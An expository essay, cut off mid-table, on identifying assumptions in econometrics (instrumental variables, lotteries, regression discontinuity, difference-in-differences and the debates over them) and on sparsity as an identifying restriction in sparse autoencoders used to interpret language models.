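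But LaLonde also found a bad estimate that passed. One of his comparison groups for the female trainees was 118 women who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $100 of the trainees', with or without adjustment, and every method he tried gave an estimated programme effect of about $3,000, which is roughly $2,100 too high. The standard error was about $540, so chance is an unlikely explanation. LaLonde could not see how a researcher without the experiment would have known that this estimate was wrong.

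Economists have since reanalysed his data many times with better methods. Imbens and Xu used a group of 185 male trainees whose records go back to 1974. They dropped survey members who did not resemble any trainee, along with the few trainees without a counterpart in the survey, and applied ten estimators to the rest. With one of the surveys, the results clustered around $1,911, the experimental estimate for the same trainees.

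The placebo tests failed, which casts doubt on unconfoundedness despite this apparent success. When Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, all the estimators gave large negative effects. This test did not adjust for 1975 earnings and employment, so adjusting for them in the main analysis might have removed the bias. With the other survey, however, the main estimates were all negative, while the experimental estimate was $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out agreement. Imbens and Xu concluded that modern methods reliably estimate the difference in outcomes between similar-looking participants and non-participants, which equals the effect of the programme only if unconfoundedness holds. Placebo tests do support unconfoundedness in another of their examples, a study of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings from before their wins.

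### Instrumental variables and a lottery

Random assignment can also help when people do not comply with it. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some winners never enrolled, and some losers got Medicaid by another route. Comparing the insured with the uninsured would bring back the selection problem, because people chose whether to enrol. Researchers can avoid this by comparing winners with losers, but that measures the effect of winning the lottery, not of having insurance.

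*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) showed what an analyst must assume to get from one to the other, and combined independence and exclusion in a single condition. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) states four separate assumptions. For a lottery, they are as follows.

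- Independence: winning is unrelated to people's potential outcomes, and to whether they would take the treatment if they won or if they lost.
- Exclusion: winning affects the outcome only by changing whether people take the treatment.
- Relevance: winning changes whether at least some people take the treatment.
- Monotonicity: nobody does the opposite of what the lottery encourages, by taking the treatment if they lose and refusing it if they win.

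Suppose that 60% of winners and 20% of losers take the treatment, and that the average outcome is 0.8 higher among winners. Under monotonicity, 20% of people would take the treatment whatever happened, 40% would never take it, and the other 40% would take it only if they won. Economists call this last group compliers. Winning makes no difference to the outcomes of the first 60% of people, because it does not change their treatment and, by exclusion, affects nothing else. The whole difference of 0.8 therefore comes from the compliers, and the average effect on them is

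0.8 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 2.0.

This is the same ratio that identified the slope of demand from fuel costs. It measures the average effect for compliers only, and critics have complained that such effects are too local to be useful.

Now suppose that winning itself adds 0.2 to everyone's outcome, perhaps because it cheers people up. Then only 0.6 of the difference comes from the treatment, and the true effect on compliers is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The shares and averages in the records are the same in both cases. Dividing by the difference in take-up also magnifies the error. If take-up differed by 10 percentage points instead of 40, the same 0.2 would add 2.0 to the estimate.

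Random assignment therefore ensures independence but not exclusion. Imbens and Angrist discuss the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which Angrist had used to study how military service affected men's later earnings. The lottery numbers were random, but if men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, and college raised their earnings, the lottery would have affected earnings through college as well as through military service.

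Monotonicity can also fail. Imbens and Angrist imagine two officials who screen applicants for a social programme, one more lenient overall than the other. Even if applicants are assigned to officials at random, the stricter official may accept some people whom the more lenient one would reject, because the two weigh the criteria differently.

In the lottery, suppose 50% of people are compliers, 10% do the opposite, and another 10% always take the treatment. Take-up is still 60% among winners and 20% among losers. If the treatment raises the outcome by 1 for compliers and by 5 for those who do the opposite, the difference between winners and losers is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0. The analyst would report no effect even though the treatment helps both groups.

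As with fuel costs, the analyst can check relevance directly. Imbens and Angrist described exclusion and monotonicity as untestable, but econometricians later found that the assumptions can fail jointly in ways that show up in data. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) credits Toru Kitagawa with the first such test for a binary treatment. If the assumptions hold, the treated losers are all people who would take the treatment anyway, while the treated winners include such people and the compliers. So for any range of outcomes, the share of winners who are treated and fall in that range must be at least as high as the corresponding share of losers. If 5% of losers but only 3% of winners were treated and had outcomes above 10, at least one assumption would be false. The test could easily miss a bonus of 0.2, because the compliers' outcomes would hide it. Słoczyński and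 colleagues add that these tests have had limited influence on applied work.

A valid lottery can also leave the analyst with a choice of estimand. In Oregon, the chance of winning depended on household size and, in the survey that recorded outcomes, on the survey wave, so analysts must adjust for both. Słoczyński and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In the full sample of 23,441 people, all three gave an estimated increase of about one outpatient visit every six months from Medicaid. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the estimates were 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3 visits, and only the first is an average over all compliers. The standard method, which gave 2.8, put 60% of the weight on the first wave, which contained only 35% of the compliers and had the smallest effect. The sample is tiny, but the method would calculate the weights in the same way in a large one.

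When nobody has randomised the instrument, the estimate also depends again on assumptions about the form of the equations. In another of their examples, the instrument is whether a person's employer offers a 401(k) retirement plan, which is related to the person's age and income. Economists had adjusted for these in a simple way and estimated that joining a plan made people 2.7 percentage points more likely to hold another kind of retirement account. With more flexible adjustments for the same characteristics, the estimate fell to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

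### Cutoffs and changes over time

A regression discontinuity design uses a rule that changes the treatment abruptly at a cutoff. In Israel classes may have at most 40 pupils, so a school with 39 in a year group usually teaches them together and a school with 41 splits them in two. Angrist and Victor Lavy compared schools on either side of such cutoffs and found higher achievement where classes were smaller. They had to assume that the schools were otherwise alike. Angrist and Pischke describe several checks. The analyst can narrow the range around the cutoff and see whether the estimate holds, or use family background as a placebo outcome, since class size cannot change it. Justin McCrary developed a test for whether observations cluster just past the cutoff, which would suggest that people arranged to be there. In Chile, where the limit was 45, class sizes fell sharply at the cutoffs but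 household characteristics changed as well. The Chilean system is mostly private, and wealthier families had probably ended up in the schools with smaller classes. These checks can reveal differences only in what the analyst has measured.

Difference-in-differences compares how outcomes change in a place that adopts a policy with how they change in a place that does not. David Card and Alan Krueger used it to study the minimum wage, as Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*. New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, so the estimate is the change in employment in New Jersey minus the change in Pennsylvania. The method allows for permanent differences between the states, but it assumes that employment would have followed parallel trends without the new law. Analysts usually check whether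 the trends were parallel before the policy changed. Angrist and Pischke show that homicide rates in the United States and Canada moved roughly together for half a century, through sharp changes in American death penalty policy, which suggests that those changes had little effect on murder. In LaLonde's data the check fails. The male trainees' average earnings fell from about $2,900 to about $1,500 in the two years before training, so they would probably have recovered somewhat without it. Despite the false assumption, the difference in earnings growth between trainees and household heads was $425, closer to the experimental result than any other estimate that used household heads as the comparison group.

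Analysts can directly test only assumptions about what they observe, such as take-up, overlap and earlier trends. Exclusion, unconfoundedness and parallel trends after a policy change all concern what would have happened otherwise. A placebo test provides evidence about them only under the further assumption that whatever would bias the real estimate would also show up in the placebo. A failure is therefore usually more informative than a pass. Support for what remains untested has to come from knowing how the lottery, the class-size rule or the law came about.

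### How far practice changed

Angrist and Pischke searched a database of economics publications for phrases such as "identification strategy" and "research design". They found 19 results for 1970–1989 and 742 for 1990–2009, but acknowledged that a study can use these phrases without having a good design.

More recently, Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, used language models to extract the claims from 44,852 working papers and record how each one was supported. The average share of a paper's claims that rested on experiments, instruments, cutoffs, difference-in-differences or similar designs rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. Changes in the mix of fields explain less than a tenth of the rise. The share varies widely by field, averaging 41.9% in health economics since 2000 but 12.9% in macroeconomics, where Sims had made his complaint.

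*Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used a looser measure and found a smaller gap. In 2024, 63% of papers in applied microeconomics mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, compared with 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and other fields. Outside applied microeconomics, most of the growth came from difference-in-differences. Designs based on instruments or cutoffs, which require a more specific source of variation, spread much less.

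Political science has moved in the same direction. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles from 156 journals. Among quantitative studies that try to explain something, the share with a design-based approach rose from 15% in 2003 to 40% in 2023, while the share relying mainly on a statistical model fell from 57% to 39%. Survey experiments made up 44% of the design-based studies in 2023. They randomly vary the information that respondents read, but usually show only how a text shifts stated attitudes. Excluding them, the design-based share reached only 27%. About a fifth of the non-experimental design-based studies included placebo tests. Torreblanca and colleagues call the change a partial reform. Their classifications are approximate, since the language model's label for research design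 matched the human coders' in 73% of a test sample.

In *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Pepinsky replied that such counts understate the movement's influence. Researchers also learned from it to avoid causal language when they have no credible design, and the counts miss this change when the result is a good descriptive paper.

The counts could also overstate the improvement, because they record which design a paper uses and not whether its assumptions are believable. Rovera and colleagues asked three experts to assess 24 papers independently, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.93 on which design a paper used and 0.75 on detailed questions about how well the researchers had applied it. On the detailed questions, agreement was only 0.68 for instrumental variables and 0.69 for difference-in-differences,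 but each figure comes from just two papers.

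## Objections to the credibility revolution, and the replies

Even a study whose design every expert approves can answer a different question from the one people asked. Deaton (2010) made this objection in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, using an invented example. The World Bank wants to know whether China should build railway stations to reduce poverty. Its economists can't simply compare cities with and without stations, because railways tend to go where there is already business. They look for an instrument, such as a government list of special development zones, an earthquake that destroyed some stations, or a meeting of rivers that attracted early industry and later the railway.

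### Whose effect an instrument measures

If a station had the same effect everywhere, all valid instruments would give the same answer. But stations help some cities more than others, and each instrument measures the average effect in the cities where it changed whether there was a station. Suppose the zones led remote cities to build stations that cut their poverty rates by 6 percentage points, while the rivers led old industrial towns to build stations that cut theirs by 1 point. Both estimates are correct, but neither is the average for all Chinese cities. An overidentification test would detect the difference even though both exclusion restrictions hold.

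Deaton objects that economists should define the estimand first and then look for a method that delivers it, but with instrumental variables the choice of instrument determines the estimand. He compared this to the old story of the man who searches where the light is good, except that economists have some control over the light. He said they let it fall anywhere and then claim they were looking for whatever it shows.

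Randomisation does not solve this problem. Suppose the Chinese government chooses half of its cities as zones by tossing a coin. One fifth of all cities would build a station whether or not they are chosen, and a station would cut their poverty by 2 points. Another two fifths would build only if chosen, and a station would cut their poverty by 6 points. The rest never build. Stations then exist in all of the first group and half of the second, so the average reduction in cities with stations is 4 points, but the instrumental-variable estimate is 6. Deaton, following James Heckman's argument, showed that the two figures are equal only if the average effect is the same in cities that build only if chosen as in those that would build anyway, or if no city builds without being chosen.

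Averages can also combine effects that a policymaker would want to separate. Heckman and Urzúa (2021), in *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models*, consider young Americans who can finish high school, drop out, or take the GED, an exam that substitutes for the diploma. Making the GED easier attracts some people who would have dropped out and others who would have graduated. If half of the new GED takers come from each group, and the would-be dropouts gain $2,000 a year while the would-be graduates lose $2,000, the instrumental-variable estimate is zero. A government that concluded the GED makes no difference would miss the case for offering it only to dropouts.

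The economist cannot learn the two effects, or how many people came from each group, from the instrument alone. Heckman and Urzúa recommend a structural model, which describes how people choose as well as what happens to them. Data on choices can then identify the share of people from each group. To separate the effects, the economist also needs incentives that vary enough to practically rule out one of the options. If almost nobody could graduate, for example, nearly everyone who took the GED would otherwise have dropped out.

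Heckman and Urzúa (2010) point out in *Comparing IV With Structural Models* that a key assumption behind the extra information, though it sounds strong, can be tested instead of imposed. They also endorse what they call Marschak's Maxim, that economists should answer a well-posed economic question with the method that needs the fewest assumptions.

Guido Imbens, who had helped to develop the theory of local effects, replied to both papers while they were still in draft. *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens 2009) argues that the effect on compliers is often the only one economists can estimate credibly, without claiming that it is usually the one they want. In the Vietnam draft, men in poor health never served whatever their lottery number, so the data cannot show how service would have affected their earnings. The test that Heckman and Urzúa have in mind is easy to apply here, and the data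 fail it because the lottery did not push the probability of serving close to zero for one group and close to one for the other.

Whether compliers are the right group to study depends on the policy. Imbens noted that a government that wanted to compensate men for being drafted against their will would want exactly the average effect for compliers. That average would not suit a government planning a universal draft.

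Imbens thought economists should report both the local average treatment effect and a range for the whole population, rather than the range alone, because opposite findings can produce the same range. He illustrated this with a drug trial, but the survival rates in the 2009 working paper do not produce the matching ranges he described, so the figures here are different. Half of the patients who are offered the drug take it, and patients who are not offered it cannot get it.

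| | Compliers without the drug | Compliers with the drug | Refusers without the drug | Range for the average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 50% survive | 25% survive | 25% survive | −25 to +25 points |
| Trial B | 25% survive | 50% survive | 75% survive | −25 to +25 points |

Nobody knows whether the refusers would have survived on the drug, so the range allows for anything from all of them dying to all of them surviving. A doctor who saw only the ranges could not tell the trials apart, even though the drug harmed the compliers in one and helped them in the other.

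Deaton also complained that an experiment identifies the average effect but not the median effect. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 without a programme, and three similar people score 1, 2 and 3 with it. The programme may have done nothing, or it may have raised two people's scores by 1 and lowered the third's by 2, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Imbens answered that a planner cares about the distribution of scores under each policy, which the experiment does identify. That is a good answer for a planner who doesn't mind who gets which score, but not for a politician who needs to know how many voters the programme would hurt.

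Structural and instrumental-variable methods often produce the same estimate. Kline and Walters proved in *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence* that for a widely used class of structural models, including a well-known one of Heckman's, the estimated effect on compliers is algebraically equal to the instrumental-variable estimate. The extra assumptions in these models therefore matter only when economists use them to draw conclusions about people other than compliers.

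### Quarter of birth, rainfall and Egypt

Other critics accept the question but doubt the answer, because they think design-based studies rely on assumptions as strong as the old ones, only about the instrument instead of the equations. The standard example is a 1991 study by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, who used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. American laws allow pupils to leave school at a certain age, and those born early in the year reach that age with slightly less schooling.

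Suppose that men born late in the year have 0.1 more years of schooling on average and earn 1% more. Dividing 1% by 0.1 gives an estimated return of 10% for each year of school. But suppose that half of the 1% comes from differences between families who have children at different times of year. The true return is then 5%. As in the lottery example, the division magnifies a small violation of the exclusion restriction. Kasey Buckles and Daniel Hungerman later found that season of birth is related to family background.

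The instrument's weakness causes a separate problem. An economist can turn quarter of birth into many instruments by letting its effect on schooling differ between years or states. Angrist and Pischke acknowledge the influential argument by John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker (1995) that using many weak instruments biased some of the 1991 estimates.

The bias arises from the usual two-step method, in which the economist predicts each man's schooling from the instruments, then regresses earnings on the prediction. With 100 men and 50 instruments that have no influence on schooling, the prediction will still match about half of the variation in schooling by chance. That half is correlated with ability and ambition, just as schooling itself is, so the estimate tends towards the ordinary regression slope, which the instruments were supposed to improve on. With 100 instruments, the prediction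 would match schooling perfectly, and the two slopes would be identical. If the instruments have some real influence and their number stays fixed, a large enough sample removes this bias, but not the bias from family background.

Many economists defend an instrument by saying it comes from outside the system they are studying. Deaton calls such a variable external and argues that this is not enough. One of his examples is rainfall, which economists have used as an instrument for economic growth in studies of civil war. Wars do not cause rain, so rainfall is external. But the exclusion restriction requires that rain affect war only through growth, and rain can also make roads impassable for an army. Jonathan Mellon has catalogued potential violations of this restriction for weather instruments. The popularity of these instruments is also a reason to doubt them. If one researcher uses rain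 as an instrument for farm income and another uses it for voter turnout, each relies on an effect of rain that the other must assume does not influence their outcome.

Deaton's most striking example comes from research on foreign aid. Countries in trouble receive more aid, so a simple regression makes aid look harmful. In a study by Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian, an extra 1% of GDP in aid is associated with growth about 0.1 percentage points a year slower. To avoid this problem, much of the literature uses an indicator for Egypt as an instrument, since Egypt gets a lot of American aid because of its peace agreement with Israel. With instruments, Rajan and Subramanian found that aid had a weak or zero effect. Deaton praised their care but rejected the instrument, because Egypt differs from other countries in many ways that could affect its growth. Angrist and Pischke had cited the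 same study as evidence that good designs can address big questions.

Their general reply is that critics can see where to look when a design is clear, and they describe the re-examination of well-known studies, including the one on quarter of birth, as mostly constructive. This is an advantage over a fifty-equation model, where a critic hardly knows where to begin. But making bad assumptions easier to find doesn't ensure that researchers stop relying on them, and aid researchers went on using the Egypt instrument.

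### Carrying an effect to a new setting

A government considering a policy usually wants to know what will happen in a place or at a scale that no study has covered. In 2010, Michael Keane, Sims, and Aviv Nevo with Michael Whinston each argued that predicting this requires a model. Heckman and Pinto give the argument its philosophical basis in *Econometric Causality* (2023). They define a causal effect by a thought experiment in which one input changes and the others stay fixed. Economists can define an effect this way without any data, and must then ask separately whether data can identify it. A finding carries over to new conditions through relations that stay the same when their inputs change. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called such relations autonomous.

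Heckman and Pinto object that the potential-outcomes approach seldom goes beyond comparing treated people with untreated ones. It works poorly when one person's treatment affects another, or when a large programme changes prices for everyone. It also leaves out the simultaneous equations that economists had developed for markets with supply and demand curves. They accept that the approach works for a limited class of problems, but worry about economists who use nothing else.

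Angrist and Pischke replied that all evidence about causes is local, and that adding a general theory does not make the data more representative. In their view, researchers generalise by accumulating studies. For example, an experiment in Tennessee cut class sizes from about 25 to 15, and its result may not hold for a cut from 40 to 30. But credible studies from several advanced countries, with classes ranging from a few pupils to about 40, mostly find that cutting a class by ten pupils raises test scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. This agreement is reassuring about class size, which has been studied many times, but the approach helps less with a policy that nobody has tried.

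Angrist and Pischke also questioned whether structural models predict well. To forecast how a merger will affect prices, economists often estimate demand for each brand, assume a form of competition between firms, and simulate the industry with and without the merger. When researchers checked such simulations against real mergers, the forecasts of air fares were poor, and those for breakfast cereals, motor oil and syrup matched design-based estimates badly. In a related test on a new brand of toilet paper, one of three models came reasonably close. These results are a serious problem for the models. However, Angrist and Pischke concede that regulators must decide on a merger before its effects can be measured. Regulators therefore need some model, and past mergers can help them choose it.

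Imbens showed how experiments can support that kind of prediction. Suppose the effect of a price increase on purchases depends on income. In one state, with an average income of $50,000, an experiment finds that a $1 increase reduces purchases by 2 units per household. In another, with an average of $80,000, the reduction is 1.4 units. An economist who assumes that the effect changes linearly with income would predict a reduction of 1.6 units in a state with an average of $70,000. Alternatively, an economist can estimate a structural model in one state and test it by predicting the result of an experiment in another, much as LaLonde tested methods for evaluating training.

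Macroeconomists especially need such combinations. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) point out in *Identification in Macroeconomics* that the US Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists to make sure its interest rate decisions respond to the economy, so those decisions are not random. Even the results of a clean natural experiment may not hold under other conditions. The effect of government spending, for example, depends on how the central bank reacts to it. Nakamura and Steinsson propose using estimated causal effects as targets that a good model should reproduce, and rejecting models that miss them.

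Nakamura and Steinsson's examples include research on the fall in American house prices before and during the recession of 2007–2009. Atif Mian and colleagues compared cities, and their instrument was how easily builders could add houses in each one. They estimated that a 1% fall in housing wealth reduced consumption by 0.6% to 0.8%. This estimate does not measure the national effect, because comparing cities removes anything that affected them all. But it is evidence against an influential model in which the effect is zero. Several other models remain consistent with it, so the evidence identifies a set of models rather than one. Nakamura and Steinsson admit that the instrument is controversial. If it is invalid, economists may reject the right model.

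### When an assumption becomes a convention

Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of a research community that needs identifying assumptions to learn anything. In their main example, researchers want to know how altruistic people are, but the participants in their experiments also want to look good. The average result of a study is

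s = ω₁ + θω₂ + ε,

where ω₁ is true altruism, ω₂ is the strength of the wish to look good, ε is random noise, and θ is how far the study has failed to remove that wish. The community knows θ for each study but not ω₁ or ω₂. Only one assumption, θ = 0, would allow repeated studies of the same kind to identify ω₁.

For each study, the community compares the results it would expect given the study's actual θ with those it would expect if θ were zero. If the two differ by more than a fixed tolerance, it ignores the study. Otherwise it accepts the study and updates its beliefs as if θ were exactly zero.

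Standards rise as the community learns. Their formula implies that the highest acceptable θ is proportional to √(1 + σ²), where σ is the remaining uncertainty about altruism. If σ starts at 1 and the cut-off is 0.28, the cut-off falls towards 0.2 as σ approaches zero. Because the cut-off never reaches zero, the community keeps accepting slightly contaminated studies. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all studies, those accepted in the long run have an average θ of 0.1. With ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 2, the community eventually becomes certain that altruism is 1.2.

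The community could have avoided this mistake by comparing studies. If studies with θ = 0.1 average 1.2 and those with θ = 0.2 average 1.4, the difference implies that ω₂ is 2, so ω₁ must be 1. Ellis and Spiegler attribute the mistake to judging each study in isolation, which they think researchers normally do.

In another example, modelled on how macroeconomists calibrate their models, a researcher can learn only the sum of two quantities from the data. The researcher picks the quantity that seems more certain, fixes it at its best estimate, learns about the other, and later switches their roles. Eventually the researcher knows the sum and is completely confident about both quantities, but is almost surely wrong about each. Early results also have a lasting influence on the answer.

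These theorems are about an invented community of researchers. The paper's evidence that real researchers behave this way is the casual observation that seminar participants and referees debate an identification strategy before publication, while people who cite the study later rarely do. The paper concedes that its assumption is extreme. Quarter of birth is a counterexample, since economists kept questioning that instrument for years after publication. The Egypt instrument fits the model much better.

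### Credible, testable and relevant

The debate suggests three questions to ask about an identifying assumption. One is whether the assumption is credible or merely convenient. Knowing how officials drew the lottery numbers gives us reason to believe that the numbers were random. In the altruism example, by contrast, the community assumes that θ is zero, even when it knows this is wrong, because no other value would give a unique answer.

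An assumption can be well founded even if no data could contradict it. Being testable also doesn't make an assumption true. For example, the condition that would extend the estimate to all men is testable, and the Vietnam data fail it.

Finally, an identified effect may not be relevant to the question asked. The zero in the GED example is a correct average for the people whose choices changed, but a bad guide to whether dropouts should take the exam. A relevant effect may also be unidentified. A government planning a universal draft would need to know how service affects men the old draft never took, and data from the lottery can't show this.

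## Sparsity as an identifying restriction

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that a network combines only a few of its many features in each activation. This assumption singles out one set of axes, much as leaving fuel costs out of the demand equation singled out one curve. It is an identifying restriction rather than a normalisation, because a network could instead mix hundreds of features into every activation.

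### How an SAE works

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activations each contain 768 numbers. Their standard SAE processes an activation x in three steps.

1. An encoder computes 4,096 weighted sums of the 768 numbers. Each sum is the score of one direction in the dictionary.
2. A TopK rule keeps the 40 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The result is the code z.
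3. A decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient in the code, adds up the results, and adds a fixed offset b. This gives the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts the encoder, dictionary and offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many activations. The language model does not change, and training uses no information about what the model's later layers do with the activation.

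Earlier SAEs have a penalty in place of the TopK rule. They set only negative scores to zero and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ...),

where a larger λ accepts more error in exchange for smaller coefficients. Researchers fix the length of each direction at one, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

### What the penalty selects

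Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (2, 0) and (0, 3). On the neuron axes, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2 for the first activation and 3 for the second. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the coefficients are 1.41 and −1.41 for the first and 2.12 and 2.12 for the second, so their absolute values add up to 2.83 and 4.24. Both sets of axes describe the activations exactly, but the neuron axes have the lower penalty. For a rotation through any angle θ from 0 to 90 degrees, the total penalty is 5(cos θ + sin θ). This is lowest at 0 and 90 degrees, which give the same axes apart from their order and signs.

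Axes that are not at right angles cannot lower the penalty further. Every direction has length one, so the absolute coefficients add up to at least the length of the activation, and they equal it only if a direction lies along the activation. The penalty therefore solves the rotation problem for these two activations.

The sparsity restriction fails if two concepts always occur together, so that the activation is (2, 2) whenever either is present. The sparsity penalty is then 4 for the neuron axes but 2.83 for a single direction, (0.71, 0.71). The SAE will learn the single direction, and a researcher will see one feature where the network has two. More data of the same kind will not help. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* but accept that no method can separate features that always occur together.

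The penalty can also favor the wrong axes when the concepts occur together only some of the time. Let a share s of the activations be (2, 2), and let the rest be (2, 0) or (0, 2) in equal numbers. The average penalty is 2 + 2s on the neuron axes and 2.83 on the turned axes, whatever s is. The turned axes therefore have the lower penalty if the concepts occur together in more than 41% of activations.

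With a larger dictionary, the SAE can keep both original directions and add the merged one. The penalty for the activation (2, 2) is then 2.83 instead of 4, however rare that activation is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one direction for each colour and each shape uses two of its six directions to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one direction for each of the nine combinations uses only one. The penalty is therefore lower with the nine-direction dictionary, although the network has no "blue square" feature.

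Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extended this reasoning to dictionaries large enough to give each activation its own direction. The optimal dictionary then does so, because a direction that points straight at an activation always minimizes the objective for that activation. Such a dictionary only lists the data, so the researcher's choice of dictionary size is a further restriction, which sparsity does not supply.

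Hierarchical features cause another problem. Suppose the network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a labrador, so labradors are at (1, 1) and other dogs at (1, 0). If the SAE uses the network's own directions, the sparsity penalty, which sums the feature activations, is 2 for labradors and 1 for other dogs. If it uses (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the penalty is 1.41 for labradors and still 1 for other dogs. The SAE will therefore learn the second pair, and its apparent "dog" feature will be inactive for labradors. Researchers call this absorption. Dorrell proved that under this kind of penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is, unless the two directions coincide. Failing to find a general "dog" feature is therefore no evidence that the network lacks one.

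Dorrell also checked a real SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. None of about 14 million pairs of features broke the condition on text like the training data, but some did on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia. The SAE was close enough to optimal for the theorem to describe it, so the absence of hierarchies on familiar text is partly a product of the method.

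The sparsity rule also carries assumptions about geometry, which Hindupur and colleagues analysed in 2025. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, a direction becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so its active region lies on one side of a flat boundary. The direction can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Under the TopK rule, the k directions with the highest scores are active. Moving an activation twice as far from the offset doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rule cannot separate two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances. TopK also activates the same number of directions for every input, however complex the input is.

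These choices can change conclusions about a network. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took SAEs of different families trained on the same language model and deleted features that respond to a single word. In two families, the deletion had a lasting effect on the model's prediction of that word. In a third, the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank 96–98% of the time. The type of sparsity rule did not explain the difference, so other details of training are the likely cause.

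### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians studied this problem long before SAEs, starting with the case where the dictionary is known. If two codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero. Such a code is therefore unique if every set of 2k dictionary directions is linearly independent.

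One way to guarantee this is incoherence, which means that no two directions are closely aligned. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. By a 2003 theorem of David Donoho and Michael Elad, a code is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active directions. If μ = 0.1, a code with up to five active directions is unique.

This guarantee is out of reach for the Pythia SAEs. There is no room for 4,096 perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, and a standard bound says that

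μ² ≥ (4096/768 − 1)/4095,

so μ is at least 0.033. Even a perfectly spaced dictionary of that size would guarantee uniqueness only up to 15 active directions, and these SAEs have 40. Real dictionaries are not perfectly spaced. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained SAEs on a language model with and without a penalty on overlapping directions, and found the most overlap in the SAE without one.

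The restricted isometry property is a less demanding condition for codes of this length. It says that for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Any small set of directions must behave almost like perpendicular axes, preserving lengths to within a small margin. Many randomly generated dictionaries have this property, but nobody can check a given one exhaustively, because 4,096 directions contain more than 10⁹⁶ different sets of 40.

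When the dictionary is also unknown, features must appear in varied combinations in the data, because otherwise merged directions fit equally well. Some methods create this variation by design. For example, sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between paired inputs.

Peng and colleagues proved a strong theorem of this kind. Suppose that a dictionary of M directions reproduces every activation exactly, with at most K active at once, and that it satisfies the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. Suppose also that every set of K directions occurs together, in amounts that vary freely. Then any alternative dictionary that also reproduces every activation, satisfies the same bound, and has either the same M and K or a smaller K must contain the same directions, possibly in a different order. An alternative with fewer than M directions must sometimes have at least 2K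 active at once.

This theorem rules out the "blue square" dictionary. If the amounts of blue and square vary independently, nine fixed directions used one at a time cannot reproduce every activation. But the argument requires exact reconstruction, which real SAEs do not achieve, so a merged direction that fits approximately may still be worthwhile.

### Near-identifiability with reconstruction error

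Nelson and colleagues allowed for such errors. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two of them, trained separately on unlimited data, have almost the same dictionaries and codes apart from order and sign. Such agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the network's true features. For example, economists who all wrongly exclude frost from the demand for coffee will agree on the same wrong slope, −1/3.

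Their first theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. A version of their construction with two active directions uses the dictionary

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two directions, each multiplied by 3, and also the sum of the last two, each multiplied by 2.24. Both codes are exact and have two active directions, so the TopK rule does not favor either. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore assign entirely different features to the same input. A penalty on coefficient size would select the second code, but smaller coefficients do not make it the true one. The theorem establishes that such dictionaries exist at any level of sparsity from two active directions upwards, but not that trained SAEs have them.

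Their second theorem states when two SAEs must nearly agree. Both have to satisfy six assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Approximate restricted isometry | The directions active for any two observed inputs, taken together, nearly preserve lengths |
| Rich co-occurrence | For every direction, some two inputs have that direction in common and no other. Any two directions also occur in a pair of inputs that have none in common |
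| Small error | The reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit for every input |
| Diverse codes | When a given set of directions is active, their amounts vary enough to fill a region of k dimensions |
| Bounded data | Activations cannot be arbitrarily long |
| Least-squares codes | Given which directions are active, the coefficients are those that minimise the error |

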